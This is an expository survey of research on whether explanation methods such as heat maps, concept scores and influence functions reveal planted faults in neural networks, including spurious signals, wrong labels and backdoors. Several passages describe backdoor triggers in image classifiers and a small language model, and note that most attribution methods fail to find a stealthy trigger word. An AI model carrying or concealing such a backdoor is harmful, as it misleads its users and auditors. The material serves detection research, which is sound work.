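Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, objected to using the checks to rank methods. The checks favour noisy methods, and random noise scores extremely well, because two unrelated noisy maps barely resemble each other. Resetting the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the reset layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should still ignore the lake. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation even did better than gradient methods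 when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

These are good reasons not to treat a bigger change in the map as a better explanation. But a map that stays the same after a reset still cannot reveal the reset. This may not matter much in practice, because resetting the top layer ruins the model's accuracy, and an ordinary test would show that.

### What people did with the explanations

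Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the breed that a model predicted for each, and a heat map, and then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Unlike the wolf and husky study, this one included a normal model. The paper gives these median ratings:

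| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The model with random labels had a more extreme fault than the 10% of flipped labels in the earlier test. Participants also rejected a model with a reset top layer and a model faced with breeds it had not been trained on. In all these cases they mostly gave wrong predictions as their reason, and seldom the heat maps. (The median of 2 for SmoothGrad is inconsistent with the mean of 1.31 in the paper's appendix, so one of these figures is probably a mistake.)

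The spurious backgrounds are the most informative condition because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the predictions were presumably mostly right and the heat maps were the main clue. Most participants said that the maps failed to highlight what they expected. With gradients, the mean rating fell from 3.88 for the normal model to 2.35 for the faulty one, and with SmoothGrad it fell from 3.77 to 1.98. With integrated gradients, it was slightly higher for the faulty model (3.05) than for the normal one (2.81). Yet integrated gradients had scored 0.85 against the relaxed background mask, a little higher than the other two methods, so a fault can be present in a heat map without the map helping anyone to reject the model.

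The study may overstate how much people relied on predictions because, as a reviewer pointed out, participants could choose only one reason for each rating. A wrong label is more obvious than an odd heat map, so someone who used both would probably have chosen the label. The reviewer suggested asking only about images that the model classified correctly. Adebayo and colleagues added that people might depend more on explanations in a task they know less about than dog breeds. Still, checking the predictions first was a sensible strategy for three of the four faults, and it took no extra effort.

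### Faults outside the four categories

Another reviewer called the categories "neither sound nor complete". They are based on the assumption that a developer trains a model once, on labelled data. Many models are first pretrained to learn general patterns from a large unlabelled collection, and a poor collection can introduce faults before the developer adds any labels. Some pretraining also teaches a model to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones, and a bad choice of dissimilar examples is another possible fault. The reviewer also doubted that every fault has a single source. For example, it is unclear whether the data or the model is at fault when a tiny, deliberate change to an image causes a wrong prediction.

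This objection has become more important since 2020 because pretraining is now the normal way to build a language model. Adebayo and colleagues accepted that their scheme might not fit faults with several causes. They also named two faults they did not test: layers accidentally frozen during training, and test inputs processed differently from the training data.

### Tables, text and sound

The reviewers also complained that every experiment used images. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on tables, images and text. Like unit tests in software, each test in the benchmark isolates one behaviour. Most of the tests on tables use small networks whose weights the team set by hand, so the correct attributions are known.

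The best method changed from test to test. Integrated gradients was exactly right on a hand-built network in which one feature changes the effect of another, whereas a sampling version of SHAP made errors. When one feature cancelled another, the sampling version did better, with an error of 0.055 against 0.175 for integrated gradients. One test also showed that a popular software library applied a step of DeepLIFT in the wrong place, which gave high scores to features that had no effect on the predicted class. An engineer using the library might have mistaken this error for a fault in the model.

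For images, the team trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. In the clean control, every shape appeared equally often on every background. In the faulty version, the backgrounds helped to predict the shape. For a convolutional network, the usual design for images at the time of the birds-and-dogs study, about 95% of the attribution fell on the shape in the control, compared with 50% to 53% in the faulty model. For a vision transformer, a newer design that can compare distant parts of an image directly, the figures were about 70% and 49% to 58%. Because about 30% of the attribution fell on the background even in the transformer trained on clean data, an engineer without a control could easily suspect a spurious correlation that the training data did not contain.

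The text test used a small language model that Lee and colleagues had trained to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. This is a simple backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. They made two versions, the second of which responded to the trigger more reliably but had lost more of its general ability. The table gives the average share of the attribution that fell on the trigger word.

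| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation (remove one part at a time) | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Integrated gradients, which had worked well on images, came last. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the method follows a smooth path from a blank input to the real one, and there is nothing halfway between two words. The results in the first column are more worrying, because no method gave the trigger even a tenth of the attribution. That version had kept more of its ordinary abilities, so it is closer to what an attacker would want. Every prompt in the test also contained the trigger, but an auditor who did not know the word would first have to come across such a prompt.

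Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) had more success with sound in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*. They added coughs at random points to recordings of happy speech in the training data for an emotion-recognition model. The model's AUC for "happy" rose from 0.76 to 0.94 because coughs had become a clue. To explain a prediction, the team silenced random stretches of the recording about 3,000 times, noted the model's output each time, and fitted a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to predict the output based on which tenths of a second were silenced. The forest's importance scores located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92.

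Bolaños and colleagues also added a cough to a recording and gave it to a model trained on the original data. The explanation mostly highlighted the word "great" and, to a lesser degree, phrases such as "fully approve", but it also gave some importance to the cough. They think this is accurate, since a cough may well affect the output of a model trained on few of them. If so, a highlighted cough does not by itself show that the training data linked coughs with happiness. They illustrate this control with a single recording and give no AUC for it, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

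*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests for this problem more directly by adding a distracting feature only to the test data. In one experiment, a bright pixel appears in the corner of every test image of one class. In another, the word "peach" appears in most test sentences of one class. The model could not have learned either link during training, so an explanation that presents the pixel or the word as a reason for the prediction is misleading.

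### Which methods have worked on which faults

Adebayo and colleagues briefly tried two other families of method on their planted faults. TCAV, the concept method, ranked the background concept in a way that suggested it could detect the spurious correlation. Influence functions also looked promising. For 50 test images with a spurious background, 91% of the most influential training images had one too, though this is hard to interpret without knowing how common such backgrounds were in the whole training set. Using a related score, they had to check an average of 11% of the training data to find wrong labels. They warned that both methods needed much more testing.

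The table combines these results. "Success" means that the explanation responded to the planted fault, though a person might still have missed it. For wrong labels, reset weights and unfamiliar inputs, the researchers compared explanations from two models, but an engineer usually has only the suspect model. "Gap" marks a combination that none of these experiments covered.

| Method family | Spurious signal | Wrong labels | Reset upper layers | Unfamiliar inputs | Trigger word in a language model |
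|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Success on images | Failure | Success | Mixed: maps look alike, rankings differ | Gap |
| Integrated gradients | Success on images, but did not help people reject the model | Failure | Mixed: signs change, outline remains | Mixed: maps look alike, rankings differ | Failure |
| LIME, SHAP | Success on images; a similar method succeeded on sound | Failure | Success | Mixed: similarity varies, rankings differ | Partial for the reliable trigger, failure for the other |
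| Guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution, some relevance propagation | Success on images | Failure | Failure | Mixed: results vary by method | Gap |
| Feature ablation | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Success for the reliable trigger, failure for the other |
| Concept methods (TCAV) | Promising in a small trial | Gap | Tried, no clear result | Gap | Gap |
| Training-data attribution (influence functions) | Promising in a small trial | Promising in a small trial | Gap | Tried, no clear result | Gap |
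| Counterfactual explanations | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Sparse autoencoders | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |

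## Can explanations reveal a fault nobody suspects?

In most of the tests with planted faults, the researchers chose inputs that contained the fault. Someone looking for an unsuspected fault can't choose inputs this way. In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested explanation methods under the conditions faced by the engineer with the knee X-ray model, who does not know that the hospital tag matters.

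### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The team used hand X-rays, from which a model estimates a child's stage of development; knee X-rays, which a model grades for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. To make a faulty model, they added a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

They then checked that each model had learned the signal. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model did not place in the marked class, and measured the share that the model switched to that class. They called a model faulty if this share, the spurious score, was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The spurious score is a good test for the fault and needs no explanation method, but only someone who already suspects the signal can compute it.

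The team compared heat maps in three ways, all using the SSIM similarity score. Known-signal detection compares the faulty model's map for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Cause for concern compares the faulty and normal models' maps for the same untagged image. If these look alike, maps of untagged images don't reveal the fault. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps for a tagged image, and a variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal one. A high score on either means that a normal model can look faulty.

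The table gives the range of average scores for the tag across the three collections.

| Measure | Desired value | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | High | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | Low | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | Low | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

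All four methods highlighted the tag to some degree in the faulty models, but they also highlighted it in normal models that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps matched the ideal map more closely for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore almost no indication of whether a model was faulty.

Blur was harder to detect. Even when the image contained it, known-signal detection was only 0.13 to 0.35. (Another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 on the hand X-rays for what appears to be the same comparison, so the result for blur is less secure than the one for tags.)

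Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no warning when the signal is unknown, but the cause-for-concern scores support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. By the paper's rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so for three of the four methods the maps of faulty and normal models differed quite a lot even on untagged images. However, retraining a normal network from a different starting point also changes its maps, and it's hard to say whether a score of 0.35 is unusual without knowing how large that change is.

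### Concepts and influential training images

TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the team tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV showed that the faulty models relied on them, and it did not falsely flag the normal models. It missed the blur even when the team tested for it. The team also checked whether a hidden fault would change the scores of ordinary concepts, using six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist. These scores did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models, so an engineer who tested only the medically sensible concepts would not have noticed the fault.

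An algorithm could propose the concepts instead. ACE, for instance, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. In the team's trial, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Influence functions did respond to all three signals. When the test image contained a signal, more of the most influential training images also contained it in the faulty model than in the normal one. However, people often check such rankings by counting how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image, and this count rose in the faulty models because a signal that marks one class gives that class's images a shared feature. An engineer relying on this check would have become more confident in a faulty model.

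### What informed and uninformed people noticed

The same paper includes a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as the participants in the 2020 study. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. These are the median ratings:

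| Shown to participants | Uninformed: normal model | Uninformed: faulty model | Informed: normal model | Informed: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with TCAV rated the faulty model below the midpoint. This makes sense because TCAV scores the suspected feature directly, while users of a heat map have to judge whether a bright patch matters. Informed participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the normal one, so knowing what to look for did not help without a way to test for it.

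SmoothGrad and TCAV helped uninformed participants a little. Participants who saw either one rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one, and one point lower than people who saw only predictions did. But their rating of the faulty model was still a noncommittal 3, which would not stop a hospital from using the model and does not identify the tag as the problem. Influential training images made uninformed participants equally doubtful about both models.

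### Did the explanation fail, or the choice of inputs?

Adebayo and colleagues say the key step is deciding to inspect an input that contains the signal. The engineer also has to ask for an explanation of the relevant output, because a map for "late puberty" may not highlight a tag that the model associates with "pre-puberty".

If she picks inputs at random, the chance of including at least one with the tag is easy to calculate. When a share $p$ of inputs carry the tag and she looks at $n$ explanations, it is

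$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 1% of inputs carry the tag, 50 explanations have about a 39% chance of including at least one tagged input, and 300 have about a 95% chance. If only 0.1% carry it, she needs about 3,000 explanations for the same 95% chance. She also has to notice the tag. If she overlooks it half the time, the effective share falls from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 explanations give her a 78% chance of noticing it at least once.

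When the fault is a visible tag, much of the failure to find it comes from the choice of inputs. Reading three hundred heat maps is tedious but feasible, and clustering the explanations can reveal rare patterns with less reading. Choosing images from every hospital and scanner type would also help, even if the reviewer suspected nothing in particular.

Examining more inputs would not have helped reveal the blur, because the heat maps barely showed it on images that contained it. It would not reduce false alarms either. A larger sample contains more tags, logos, rulers and other conspicuous objects. If the maps highlight these whether or not the model relies on them, the engineer gets a longer list of possible faults and no way to rank them.

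### Information that people cannot see

Explanations of untagged images may contain signs of the fault that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. The classifier received one explanation at a time and predicted whether it came from a faulty model. They trained it on explanations from 70 models of each kind. The explainer divergence score is its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would score 0.5.

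The table gives the range of scores across the three signals on two image datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. "Unrelated images" do not contain the signal and come from classes that were not associated with it during training.

| Explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
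| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.56–0.64 |

The scores for unrelated images are the most surprising. On 3dshapes, the classifier could almost always identify a faulty model from a heat map that would look normal to a person.

Cardozo and colleagues also dispute the earlier measures. A similarity between two heat maps and a similarity between two sets of concept scores are in different units, so the measures cannot show which type of explanation is better. They have no natural chance level either. To illustrate this, the team invented ideal heat maps that highlighted exactly what each model used, and others that were pure noise. The cause-for-concern score was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, whereas their own score was 0.82 and 0.51. (Adebayo's team had found almost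 no similarity between random images, so the value must depend heavily on how the testers produce the noise and compute the similarity.)

The criticism of the measures is fair, but the paper's subtitle claims that some explanations may be effective for detecting "unknown" spurious correlations, and this fault was not unknown, because the classifier had been trained on explanations from 70 models with the same signal. An engineer who could produce 70 models with the right fault would already know what the fault was. The classifier may also have learned to detect some other side effect of training on altered images, which would be useful only if different faults had similar side effects. Training it on squares and stripes and then testing it on noise would be much closer to the engineer's situation.

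### Comparing a suspect model with normal ones

A less demanding approach needs only normal models for comparison. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained 12 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photographs, varying only the random starting points. They tried to distinguish 24 abnormal models from these 12 using four attribution methods and Caricatures, which generates an image showing what one layer of the network responds to in a given photograph.

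For each photograph, they calculated an anomaly score:

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from the suspect model's picture to the 12 normal ones}}{\text{average distance between the normal ones}}$$

The distance was a measure of how different two pictures look to people. Dividing by the variation among normal models supplies the baseline that the cause-for-concern scores lacked. A method detected a suspect model if the model's average score over 50 random photographs was higher than that of every normal model. (A thirteenth normal model would pass that threshold by luck about one time in 13.)

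Ten of the abnormal models were trained in drastically different ways, such as on very noisy images, which in most cases lowered their accuracy. Every method detected at least nine of these. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six had backdoors. Four were trained on images, some or all of which had the number of the correct class printed in the corner. Three were trained without any images from one of the 1,000 classes, and one was trained on photographs with blurred faces. The table shows how many were detected.

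| Method | Backdoor (6 models) | Printed class number (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GradCAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided GradCAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No method covered all the faults, and the best method for backdoors was one of the worst for printed numbers. Some of these counts depend on which network measures the distance between pictures. When Denain and Steinhardt used other networks, guided backpropagation detected one backdoor with one network and five with the other.

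A second test used 40 ordinary images and 40 on which the faulty model should behave oddly, to check whether the second group had higher anomaly scores. For backdoors, integrated gradients had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99, although it had detected only one of the six models from random photographs. The method responded to the trigger only when the image contained it. This is good evidence that the choice of inputs can decide whether an explanation reveals a fault.

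Caricatures showed the opposite pattern. It detected all six backdoored models from photographs without triggers, although most of the layers it visualised were poor at separating images with triggers from those without. So a backdoor can detectably change a model's response to ordinary images, as the shape experiments also suggested. An engineer who knows that a model is unusual must still work out what is wrong with it.

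Most of the other results in this second test were poor. Over half of the AUCs were between 0.4 and 0.6, which is indistinguishable from chance. Integrated gradients scored 0.77 to 0.85 when only some training images had a printed number but, oddly, only 0.42 when all of them did. This is probably because a model trained only on images with the number also behaves strangely when it is missing, so the "ordinary" images were abnormal too.

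Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easy, so a method's failures are more informative than its successes. Real models differ in more than their starting points, which would make a faulty one harder to pick out. In half of the backdoored models, the attack altered 30% to 50% of the training data, far more than a stealthy attacker would risk.

### Constructing the missing input

Sampling cannot reveal a fault if none of the available images contain the feature that causes it. This is usual with a backdoor, because the attacker keeps the trigger secret. Feature synthesis methods instead try to construct an input that produces a chosen output. A simple version starts with a random patch, pastes it into many photographs, and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the model's score for a class, such as "bullfrog". If the model has a backdoor for that class, the patch may come to resemble the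 trigger.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the model predict "bullfrog". Four were visual styles that covered the whole image, such as wood grain. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which could make the model predict "cicada". For each patch or style, the team altered only one in 3,000 training images, so an engineer checking those images at random would need to look at about 9,000 for a 95% chance of finding a given patch or style. The patches and styles worked at least 82% of the time, while the everyday objects worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

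The team first gave 16 attribution methods images that already contained a patch trigger and measured how well each heat map matched the trigger's position. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. In a later version of their paper, Denain and Steinhardt read the same results more favorably, noting that most of the methods did locate the trigger approximately, even though an edge detector could do the same.

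The study then tested nine synthesis methods, two of them new. It surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all nine combined. Participants looked at the synthesised images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did much better than that with the best methods, but no method helped them choose correctly more than half the time on average. No method worked when the trigger was a visual style. The combination did slightly better than any single method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

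Methods that adjusted the settings of an image generator instead of individual pixels were among the most successful, and they tend to produce patches that look more like real objects. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, searches a collection of natural images for those that the model represents similarly to the synthesised patches, then keeps the ones that fool the model best. These are real pictures, so they are easier to describe than a swirl of colours.

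These methods come closer to discovery than heat maps do, because nobody has to supply an image that contains the trigger. But the researchers knew which output each trigger produced and synthesised images for that class. An auditor without this knowledge would have to repeat the process for all 1,000 classes and would have no list of eight options to choose from. A real trigger was also always present, so the survey did not measure how often people would "recognise" one in a clean model. Casper and colleagues add that models tend to learn planted triggers strongly, which may make them much easier to find than natural faults.

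They followed the paper with a competition based on the benchmark, and they also called for similar work on language. Such work has since included the trigger-word test by Lee and colleagues and audits of language models for hidden behaviours.

### Does a heat map show the fault or the most visible object?

The edge detector's success suggests a simple explanation for the false alarms, that heat maps highlight whatever stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this directly. (The team includes Haufe and Wilming, who had worked on suppressor variables.)

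In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one. The third version had no watermarks. The models trained on the confounded version had an AUC of 0.92 on new confounded images but only 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer predicted the animal, which shows that they had learned to rely on it. The models trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both.

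The team then ran five attribution methods on each test photograph, with and without the watermark. The methods were integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP, two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution, an older method related to guided backpropagation. The team divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was usually around 1 without the watermark. Adding the watermark raised it to around 2, whichever version of the data the model had trained on.

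The presence of a watermark in the photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the model's training data, confounded or balanced, explained only 2% to 3%. The confounded models gave the watermark slightly more importance on average than the balanced models, but the difference would be far too small to notice in a heat map. The models trained without any watermarks gave it the most importance.

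That last result may not be a mistake. Adding watermarks to half of the test photographs lowered these models' AUC from 0.90 to 0.87, so the unfamiliar mark disturbed their predictions, and an accurate map should give it some importance. The balanced models may also have used the watermarked pixels to subtract the mark from the animal behind it. Clark and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they describe the attributions as largely independent of the model. Even so, a watermark highlighted on the map does not reveal a fault on its own, because it could come from a model with a harmful shortcut, a model that had learned to discount the mark, or a model that had never seen one in training.

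They also reversed the colour encoding so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained models performed about as well as before. But with SHAP and one form of relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to its area instead of raising it.

The formula for integrated gradients shows how this can happen. It multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and a reference value, which is often zero. If a watermark brightens a pixel from 0.5 to 0.8 and the average gradient is 0.1, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.08. If the encoding is reversed, the same watermark changes the pixel from 0.5 to 0.2, and with a gradient of the same size the score falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

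The second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of the whole image. In the confounded version, the team darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The AUC of models trained on this version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness stopped predicting the class. But four of the five explanation methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of how the model had been trained. The fifth, Deconvolution, responded to the changes in lightness only in the confounded models, as an engineer would want, although it had failed the watermark test along with the others.

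These experiments used one common type of convolutional network and each method's default settings, so their results may not hold for every heat map. In Lee and colleagues' shape experiments, for example, the share of attribution on the background did change sharply with the training data.

Visual salience would account for much of what Adebayo and colleagues found. Maps highlight a hospital tag in faulty and normal models alike because it has sharp edges and strong contrast, while a blurred background has few edges to highlight. Salience also casts doubt on a well-known success. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a model that distinguished horses from cars, and the maps highlighted a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same settings on models that had never trained on a watermark, and the maps still highlighted it. The watermark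 in the horse photographs was in fact tied to one class, but the evidence for that came from checking which photographs had it.

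## Which methods find faults in the training data?

Checking which horse photographs had the watermark answered a question that a heat map could not, but nobody can check millions of training examples by hand. Several methods therefore rank the examples so that people can inspect the most suspicious ones first.

Training data can be faulty in at least four ways. Some examples may have wrong labels. The data may contain a spurious correlation. A group that the model will be used on may be absent from the data, or nearly absent. The data may also include examples that don't belong, such as pictures from another collection, unsafe text or leaked test questions. Researchers have studied wrong labels far more than the other faults. They have mostly used methods that score whole training examples, because heat maps barely separate right labels from wrong ones.

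### How influence functions work

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions, an old technique from statistics, to modern machine learning. Retraining a model without each training example in turn would be far too slow, so they use the already trained model to approximate the effect of removing an example.

Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss, or error, of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. At that point the examples pull the parameters in different directions, and the pulls cancel out. The gradient $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ describes the pull of one example. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, describes how firmly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place. If $z$ gets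 slightly more weight, the parameters move at the rate

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{params}}(z) = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

To get the effect on a test example, multiply by the gradient of the loss on that example:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Removing $z$ is the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})/n$. If this is negative, the model would do better on the test example without $z$.

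An engineer looking for wrong labels may have no particular test example in mind. Koh and Liang suggest using the training example $z$ itself as the test example, which gives its self-influence, $\mathcal{I}(z, z)$. This estimates how much the loss on $z$ would rise if $z$ were not in the training data. A large value means that the rest of the data provide little support for that label, so the example is worth checking.

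### A small case

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single estimate $\theta$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ for each number $x$. The average loss is smallest at the mean, so $\hat\theta = 4$. At this estimate, the gradient for each number is $4 - x$, and the Hessian is 1.

| Training value | Gradient | Size of self-influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
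| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | −6 | 36 |

Self-influence ranks 10 first by a wide margin. For a test point at 2, the gradient is $4 - 2 = 2$. The influence of 10 on the test loss is $-2 \times (-6) = 12$, so the formula predicts that removing 10 will change the loss by $-12/4 = -3$. Removing 10 actually lowers the estimate to 2 and the test loss from 2 to 0, so the predicted drop of 3 is larger than the whole loss.

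The formula is wrong here because it assumes a tiny change, and 10 is a quarter of the data. With thousands of examples, the approximation can be much better. Koh and Liang compared their predictions with the results of actual retraining on handwritten digits. The two matched closely for logistic regression and had a correlation of 0.86 for a small neural network.

A more lasting problem is that self-influence doesn't show whether 10 is a mistake. It would be 36 whether the 10 was a typing error for 1.0 or a correct measurement of something rare, so someone still has to look at the example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) likewise describes strong self-influence as typical of both outliers and wrong labels.

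In this case self-influence is exactly twice the training loss, so sorting by loss would give the same order with less computation. The two rankings can differ when a model has many parameters. If two examples have the same loss, the one with an unusual combination of features tends to have more self-influence, because few other examples constrain the model's predictions for similar inputs.

### Data Shapley, TracIn and TRAK

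Removing one example at a time can give misleading results. If the data contain two copies of a useful example, removing either copy changes nothing, so both appear worthless. *Data Shapley* (2019) avoids this by applying the Shapley value, the same idea that SHAP applies to features, to training examples. The value of example $i$ is its average contribution to performance over subsets $S$ of the other examples:

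$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $D$ is the training set and $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained only on $S$. In the small example, adding 10 to the set {1, 2, 3} raises the loss at the test point from 0 to 2, but adding it to {2} raises the loss from 0 to 8, and Data Shapley counts both increases. An exact calculation would require training a new model on every possible subset, so in practice practitioners approximate it.

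The result depends on the data used to measure performance. If the test point were 10 instead of 2, the training value 10 would be the most valuable of the four. Faulty training examples may therefore receive a high value if the test data has the same fault.

Data Shapley started a family of data valuation methods that differ in the faults they find. *LossVal* (2024) compared several of them on wrong labels and corrupted input features, and no method was best in every test. LAVA was best at finding corrupted features, while Data-OOB did well on wrong labels in classification but struggled with corrupted features.

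Later attribution methods are mainly designed to make influence estimates practical for large networks. TracIn does not use the Hessian. It takes the dot product of two examples' gradients at each of several copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints), then adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate. TRAK compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and averages its estimates over several trained models. It is mainly meant to predict how a model's output would change if it had trained on a different subset of the data, and a method can do this well without being good at finding wrong labels.

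### Do these methods beat simpler ones on wrong labels?

The simplest alternative is to sort the training examples by loss. Confident learning, as described in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025), is a little more elaborate. The engineer trains several models, each on part of the data, so that every example gets a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Each class's threshold is the average probability predicted for that class among the examples labelled with it. An example counts as a likely error if, among the classes whose thresholds it passes, the most probable one is not its label.

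For example, suppose the threshold is 0.8 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". If the model gives a picture labelled "cat" a probability of 0.35 for cat and 0.65 for dog, the method counts it as a mislabelled dog. Counting these cases for every pair of classes gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong and which classes people confuse. *Confident Learning* (2019) used the method to find existing label problems, rather than planted ones, in ImageNet, Amazon reviews and the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The flagged labels still need checking, because *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method flagged in a popular photograph collection did not match well with those that people recognised.

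In their original test of influence functions, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, trained a logistic regression to detect spam, and simulated a person checking emails in order of self-influence. Finding the flipped labels took fewer checks in this order than in order of training loss. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports that its method found over 90% of the wrong labels in MNIST with less than 1% false positives. The right and wrong labels were harder to separate in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

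Large networks add a further difficulty because they can memorise their training labels, including the wrong ones. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers until the classifiers reproduced 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. By then a wrongly labelled example has a small loss and a small gradient, so its self-influence is small too. Their method, the label-swap audit, uses the pattern of the gradient instead of its size. It tests whether the pattern would be more typical if the example had the label of the most similar other class.

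The table gives AUCs for separating wrong labels from right ones with one type of network.

| Score | Human errors, 10 classes (about 40% wrong) | Human errors, 100 classes (about 40% wrong) | Random errors, 10 classes (about 60% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss, final model | 0.757 | 0.799 | 0.757 |
| Self-influence, final model | 0.747 | 0.797 | 0.734 |
| Label-swap audit, final model | 0.965 | 0.912 | 0.995 |
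| TracIn, five checkpoints | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.842 |
| Training loss after two passes through the data | 0.980 | 0.932 | 0.992 |
| Confident learning, four extra models | 0.967 | 0.925 | 0.984 |

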